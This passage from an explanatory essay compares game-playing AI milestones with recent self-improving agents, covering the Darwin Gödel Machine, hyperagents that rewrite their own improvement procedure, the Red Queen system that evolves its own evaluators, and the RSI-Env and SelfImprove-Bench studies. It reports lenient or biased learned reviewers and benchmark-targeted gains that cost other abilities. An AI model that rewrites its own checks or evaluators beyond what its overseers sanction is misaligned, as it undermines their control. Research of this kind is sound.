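- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *E*[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < *E*[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In other words, there is always something harder to predict further ahead, but seeing more of the sequence always makes the future easier to predict. These invented errors fit both conditions:

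| Items seen so far | Error for item 20 | Error for item 30 | Error for item 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The rise in errors from left to right is novelty, and the fall from top to bottom is learnability. Random static on a television is not novel in this sense, because once the observer knows it is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it may keep surprising the observer, but it is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

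AlphaGo meets both conditions within Go. The items in its case are the versions of the program that training produced. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that people can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying its play, and argue that it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied it. Their other examples are the self-play programs for chess, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego.

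AlphaGo can't meet the definition of open-endedness forever. Go has a finite number of positions, so a program that reached perfect play would have no better strategy left to find. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by limiting how long the observer watches. On that basis, they call AdA open-ended for about a month. They also count POET as open-ended, but expect it to stop surprising the observer once its walkers can cross every kind of ground its settings allow.

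The result also depends on the observer. A mouse can't learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, and an alien engineer with far greater knowledge might find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want systems whose discoveries are useful to people. This makes the definition hard to apply, because it requires measuring how well a person can predict something as complicated as a Go strategy. People also forget, so seeing more items doesn't always help them predict the next one.

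Hughes and colleagues do not count ordinary language models as open-ended, because they learn from a fixed dataset. An observer who learned all of it would eventually have nothing new to discover. A model may seem open-ended to a person only because nobody can remember that much text.

Some researchers think language models could help decide which tasks are worth keeping, a question Clune left open. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can predict, to some extent, what people find interesting, and can choose tasks accordingly. Voyager, a 2023 program that plays Minecraft, uses a language model to propose its next goals and stores successful skills for reuse. Nobody has to write its list of goals, but the model learned what makes a good goal from human writing, including writing about Minecraft.

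### Games invented by programs

Programs could also invent whole games for people to play. Pell's METAGAME generator had produced new chess-like games in 1992, but it didn't judge whether they were good. In the 2000s Cameron Browne, a game designer and computer scientist, wrote Ludi, a program that did both. Ludi combined and altered the rules of existing board games, played the resulting games against itself, and scored them on features such as their length, how often they ended in a draw, and whether a player who fell behind could recover. Browne used people's opinions of existing games to decide how much each feature should count.

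Ludi's best-known game, Yavalath, dates from 2007. Two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row without a fourth. Suppose White has two pieces in a row, then a gap, then a third piece. White threatens to fill the gap and win, so Black has to play there. If that move gives Black three in a row, Black loses. A strong player can therefore win by forcing the opponent into a losing move, a tactic that is not obvious from the two short rules.

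A publisher sold Yavalath as a board game, so people found it worth playing for its own sake. Browne had still supplied the rules that Ludi could combine and the measures of quality. Ludi found a combination that worked, much as AlphaGo found new moves within rules that people had given it.

Language models can write a game's rules without choosing them from a fixed stock. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe new games in words and then turn each description into a working program. They trained an opponent for each game by self-play and used these opponents to test other language models. These models received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 31–36%.

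These win rates depend on how strong the opponents became in training, and they date from early 2025, so newer models would probably do better. The method can produce new games whenever researchers need them, so it is a practical answer to part of the problem problem. But the test measures how well models play the games, not whether the games are interesting, and a game that is hard for a language model can still be tedious for a person.

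Hassabis's test for true invention, which is to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, is much harder to pass. Yavalath has clever rules but nothing like Go's long record of players finding new ideas. Hassabis gave no procedure for deciding whether a new game had passed.

Depth might be the easiest of his three qualities to test. A learning program could play a new game against itself, and researchers could check how long it kept finding better strategies that people could understand and learn from. This would apply Hughes and colleagues' definition to the play a game makes possible. Self-play could give a first answer within days, whereas people took centuries to explore Go. It is harder to automate a test of whether a game is elegant or worth studying, because that depends on whether people want to keep playing.

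## What the games suggest for self-improving agents given a series of benchmarks

AlphaGo Zero revived an old argument about how fast AI could improve. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, a jump he calls "foom". The economist Robin Hanson had argued that progress would be slower, because useful AI would need a lot of knowledge about particular fields and many specialised parts from different companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his own view.

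### The 2017 exchange

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to argue that AI progress could be very fast even without self-improvement, in which a program rewrites itself. In two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them, because DeepMind improved and simplified the design. DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program got stronger. A single laboratory built it without needing parts from a market of suppliers. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But he thought that if AI progress had to be slow and depend on many companies, narrow programs should not have advanced like this either.

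Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the economy. Programmers already had simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero's method as another. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, so he thought finding one more was little evidence about whether a few would ever be enough.

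Hanson was right that a win at Go can establish little, especially since people redesigned the system. Later, broader systems partly support both him and Yudkowsky. Language models do many kinds of work after training on one simple objective, which fits Yudkowsky's view that design matters more than specialised parts. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists several things that could change his mind, including big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system. AlphaGo Zero's new network was such an innovation, but only in Go.

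Neither of them could point to a working program that rewrote its own code to get better at a benchmark. Several now exist.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber, who proposed PowerPlay, had earlier described a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes its own code and then tests the result on a coding benchmark, instead of proving that the change helps.

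It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances, and a large number of offspring lowers them.
2. A language model analyses the parent's benchmark logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
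4. The new agent takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

A simplified version of the first step divides each agent's score by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30. The system therefore keeps trying agents that it would pass over if it always chose the highest scorer. This proved useful because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

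Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from software projects in Python, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They then tried the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark that each had not seen:

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
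| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

An agent that evolved only on Python exercises also did about as well in other languages as one that had evolved on all of them. Its improvements therefore transferred, though only from one kind of programming to another. The gains were also smaller than they first appeared. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Using a short test to pick the best of many agents selects for luck as well as skill.

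The successful changes were practical. The agents learned to view a file by line numbers, replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a problem. This looks more like Hanson's gradual accumulation of detail than a sudden leap. The language model never changed, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent fell short of the best commercial agents of the time.

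### Hyperagents and an editable way of improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable because both are programming. An agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at changing its code. The step that proposes new features was fixed, and people had designed it for coding.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

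In one experiment, hyperagents had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Across five runs, the median score on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%, though the first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An existing reviewer program designed by people scored 63%. During the search, the robot's only task was to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. Most of the best hyperagents wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, which works better than standing tall.

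The researchers also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to both tasks by hand. It scored 59% on the papers, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents' score. Hyperagents therefore saved people the work of adapting the system, but did not clearly adapt it better than the researchers did.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. They moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and measured

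imp@*k* = test score of the best of *k* new agents − test score of the starting agent

With 50 new agents, the original meta agent produced an improvement of 0. Complete hyperagents from the earlier tasks produced 0.63, and their meta agents alone 0.62. Their task agents alone produced only 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agents, which make the changes. Some meta agents had written software to track scores across versions and store notes on what had worked. One note recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions, and the agent then set stricter criteria for rejection.

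Researchers on the game projects kept this kind of record. The advantage of starting with an experienced hyperagent shrank over a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine and changing evaluators

Hyperagents can't change how researchers score them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve too. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

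The search runs in stages. During each stage, one fixed evaluator scores the agents while the system develops possible replacements for it. At the end of the stage, the system compares the replacements with the current evaluator on examples that people have already answered, such as proofs with human grades. If a replacement does better, it takes over, and the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator to avoid mixing two standards.

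The comparison can pick the wrong evaluator because it only estimates each one's true accuracy, *Q*. If every estimate is within η of the truth, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2η

With estimates accurate to 3 percentage points, for example, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

This approach helped even in coding, where tests already exist. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, a version of GPT-6 Astra with little reasoning time passed 68.8% of unseen tasks. The best agent from a search with fixed evaluators passed 75.0%, and the Red Queen system, which also evolved a code reviewer, reached 82.1%.

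The results are harder to judge for scientific papers, which have no automatic test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from the best writer found with a fixed evaluator and 38.8% from a writer found by the Red Queen search at about the same cost. But one of the reviewers also came from the Red Queen search, and no human reviewers read the papers. The strictest reviewer on the panel, a program from the company Sakana AI, accepted only 2% of them.

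The experiment also exposed a problem with learned evaluators. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted papers written by AI 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers written by people. Iacob and colleagues added a reward for rejecting the AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The next reviewer treated both groups about equally, but its overall accuracy was 80%, lower than the lenient reviewer's. Researchers diagnosed the failure and chose the remedy, much as researchers had for the hardest Atari games.

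### Open goals compared with named benchmarks

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, tested whether an agent needs a benchmark to aim at. They gave the language model Qwen3.8-27B a minimal harness and up to 30 hours to improve itself. The agent could change the harness, train the model, or both. Each new version that could run took over for the next round, whether or not it scored better.

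The researchers set three kinds of goal. The first left the direction of improvement to the agent. The second named a broad ability: reasoning, knowledge, or work with computer tools. The third named a benchmark and let the agent request scores on it. Their results cover AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks on a computer's command line, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions:

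| Benchmark | Start | Open goal | Matching broad goal | Named benchmark, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| SimpleQA | 82.0% | 77.2% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

Naming the benchmark gave the best result of the three in mathematics and command-line work, but by far the worst on factual questions. The differences are small in absolute terms. The improvement on Terminal-Bench from 12.4% to 18.0% amounts to five more tasks, and the improvement on AIME amounts to two more problems. Qu and colleagues report only one result for each setting. The agent whose goal was to improve its use of computer tools scored 70.0% on AIME, ten points more than the agent aiming at AIME itself, so chance or unplanned side effects probably had a large influence.

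Gains in one area often came with losses in another. The agent that tried to improve its knowledge raised its SimpleQA score first to 85.0% with a new harness, then to 88.0% after training the model on 48 examples it put together itself. Meanwhile, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. Researchers also had two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the agent. These models did not consistently do better than the agent improving itself, perhaps because they usually stopped early. When Sol was not given a named benchmark, it used a little over one of the 30 hours available.

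### How far the improvements carry over

Games returned as a test of self-improvement in Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*. The researchers wanted tasks with explicit rules, adjustable difficulty and a supply of new examples, which are hard to get from real work. Agents improve themselves on one game and then face five levels of test:

- **G0:** a task they have already played
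- **G1:** new tasks of the same difficulty
- **G2:** harder tasks in the same game
- **G3:** another game that tests the same main ability
- **G4:** a game that tests a different ability

The researchers tested the first three systems they tried, including hyperagents, on six games each, which gives 18 combinations. Scores rose in 16 of them on new tasks of the same difficulty, in 14 on harder tasks, and in 9 on another game of the same kind. In 8, the agents did worse when they returned to a task from earlier in training. For games that test a different ability, the paper gives results only for hyperagents, which improved in 5 of 8 cases.

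Xu and colleagues express each change as a share of the possible improvement:

(score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

This measure can exaggerate changes when an agent starts close to the reference. In a farming game, one agent's score fell slightly, from 1.105 to 1.080. The reference was only about 0.074 above its starting score, so the result was −33.8%.

People who build a benchmark ladder assume that a system should get harder tests as it improves. To test this, the researchers compared training on increasingly difficult tasks with training on random tasks of medium difficulty. On hard tasks in a combat game, hyperagents trained with increasing difficulty scored 1.080, while those trained on random medium tasks scored 1.314. On hard tasks in Hero, a text game about working out rules, the scores were 0.024 and 0.082. Increasing difficulty did better on medium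 Hero tasks, at 0.152 against 0.085.

Other evidence better supports increasing difficulty gradually. In the Red Queen experiments, agents designed rewards for a robot that had to walk past a progressively larger obstacle. When the final task was jumping, all five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it. A growing obstacle calls for movements that also help with jumping. Both experiments are small, but together they suggest that the content of the harder tasks matters more than the rise in difficulty itself.

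Xu and colleagues also classified 915 changes that the agents had kept. About 88% were to prompts and memory, 12% were to the harness, and none were to the procedure for making improvements, even though hyperagents could edit it. In a separate experiment on the combat game, three variants of hyperagents had explicit permission to change the procedure, and about 20–45% of the changes they kept were to it. These variants also worked on a different harness, so the permission may not fully explain the difference.

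### Who does each job

In the game projects, people did nearly everything except play and, in later projects, adjust the network's weights. The new agents have taken over some of this work:

| Job | Game sequence | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine | RSI-Env |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Researchers and companies | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, or the agent within an open goal |
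| Building the test and score | Game designers and researchers | Benchmark makers | Benchmark makers | Benchmark makers; agents develop some evaluators | Benchmark makers; the agent makes practice tests |
| Changing the system | Researchers | Agent, from proposals by a fixed procedure | Agent, which can also edit the procedure | Agent, which can also edit the procedure | Agent, which can also train the model |
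| Choosing which versions continue | Researchers | Fixed rule | Fixed rule in the main experiments | Fixed rule | Any version that runs |
| Declaring the target beaten | Researchers, companies and players | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

The biggest shift is in who changes the system. OpenAI's engineers modified their Dota network more than twenty times during training, and an agent can now make many changes to itself without an engineer's help. But these changes are usually less fundamental than the ones researchers made between games. DeepMind replaced AlphaGo's network and its way of learning, while most self-improving agents adjust the software around an unchanged language model. Of the four RSI-Env runs where the agent improved itself without a named benchmark, only two produced a newly trained model.

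No agent in the table decides that a benchmark is used up and replaces it. An agent in RSI-Env can stop when it finds nothing more worth changing, but then the experiment ends. People replaced SWE-bench, used in the 2025 experiments, with DeepSWE in 2026, as they had replaced chess with Go.

### Whether a series supplied by people could be enough

The games give some reason to think that a series of benchmarks could lead a self-improving agent to more general methods. Deep Blue could play only chess, while DQN's algorithm worked across Atari games and MuZero's across Atari and board games. Each new target also exposed something that earlier programs lacked. Go required a better way to judge positions, poker a way to handle hidden cards, *Montezuma's Revenge* deliberate exploration, and StarCraft a remedy for self-play that kept cycling through the same strategies. Researchers found these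 gaps by trying hard tasks, without first having a theory of general intelligence. A self-improving agent might find its own gaps this way if its benchmarks were varied enough.

But the increase in generality depended on what researchers wanted. MuZero was only slightly better than AlphaZero at Go. Its main advantage was that it could also play Atari games, and in a search guided only by Go scores, there would have been little reason to choose it. Agents today also tend to make narrow changes. By Xu and colleagues' classification, only 36.5% of the changes that hyperagents kept could apply beyond a single task, and the other two systems kept even fewer. Benchmark makers can reward generality by testing agents on games they have not practised, but people still decide what kind of generality counts.

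The first argument against relying on such a series is that people had to diagnose and fix the programs that failed. When a program scored low in *Skiing*, researchers had to work out that it gave too little weight to distant rewards, then change it. They also favoured tasks that a computer could simulate and score. Success at such a task can be a poor predictor of success where the answers are uncertain and arrive late, as Watson's difficulties in cancer care showed. An agent that learns only from benchmarks may have the same difficulties.

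Self-improving agents have begun to answer the first objection by analysing their own logs, and hyperagents even built themselves a memory for lessons from earlier failures. They have made much less progress on the second. A learned evaluator can score a proof or a paper, but the Red Queen system still checks its evaluators against human decisions, and some kinds of work have few reliable human judgements to check against.

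The obvious alternative is to let programs invent their own tasks, but so far those tasks have been narrow. POET produced only obstacle courses. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) point out in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* that open-ended systems typically learn variations within one environment or a set of generated games, and do not transfer abilities between fundamentally different kinds of environment. A series that includes chess, poker, Atari and StarCraft is much more varied. The series people chose may be incomplete, but so far they have been better than programs at finding targets that require something new.

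### Waiting for the next target

Even if people can supply good targets, they may not be able to supply them fast enough. Suppose an agent works on one environment at a time, and people begin preparing the next only after it has beaten the current one. If preparation takes *w* months and solving takes *s* months, the share of time the agent spends waiting is

*w* / (*w* + *s*)

The table applies this to three environments from the game sequence. The release and success dates are real, but the preparation time of 12 months is an assumption:

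| Environment | Released | Beaten | Solving time | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | 2012 | 2020, by Agent57 | About 8 years | 11% |
| StarCraft II research interface | 2017 | 2019, by AlphaStar | About 2 years | 33% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, by GPT-6 Astra | About 5 months | About 70% |

"Beaten" means something different in each row. Agent57 passed the human benchmark in every game, AlphaStar reached the top league, and Astra got a near-perfect score with the more helpful harness. Three cases picked from a much longer list can't establish a trend, but they do show what happens to the calculation when solving gets faster.

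Once waiting takes up most of the time, a better agent makes little difference. If solving took two weeks instead of the current five months, the full cycle would shrink only from 17 months to about 12.5, and the agent would spend 96% of that time waiting.

The game researchers mostly avoided this delay by working on several targets at once. DeepMind helped release the StarCraft II interface three years before Agent57 finished the Atari set. If an environment takes time *w* to prepare and an agent solves it in time *s*, people need about *w*/*s* environments in preparation at any time to keep one agent supplied. With a 12-month preparation time, an agent as slow as the StarCraft programs needs one new environment every two years, while an agent that solves each one in two weeks needs about 26 in preparation at once.

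Language models can reduce the preparation time. Ying and colleagues needed about half an hour to make each of their small games, including human corrections. At that speed, there would probably be enough games for an agent that could learn from short, casual ones. It is much less clear that anyone could produce 26 environments a year that differ as much as poker and chess do.
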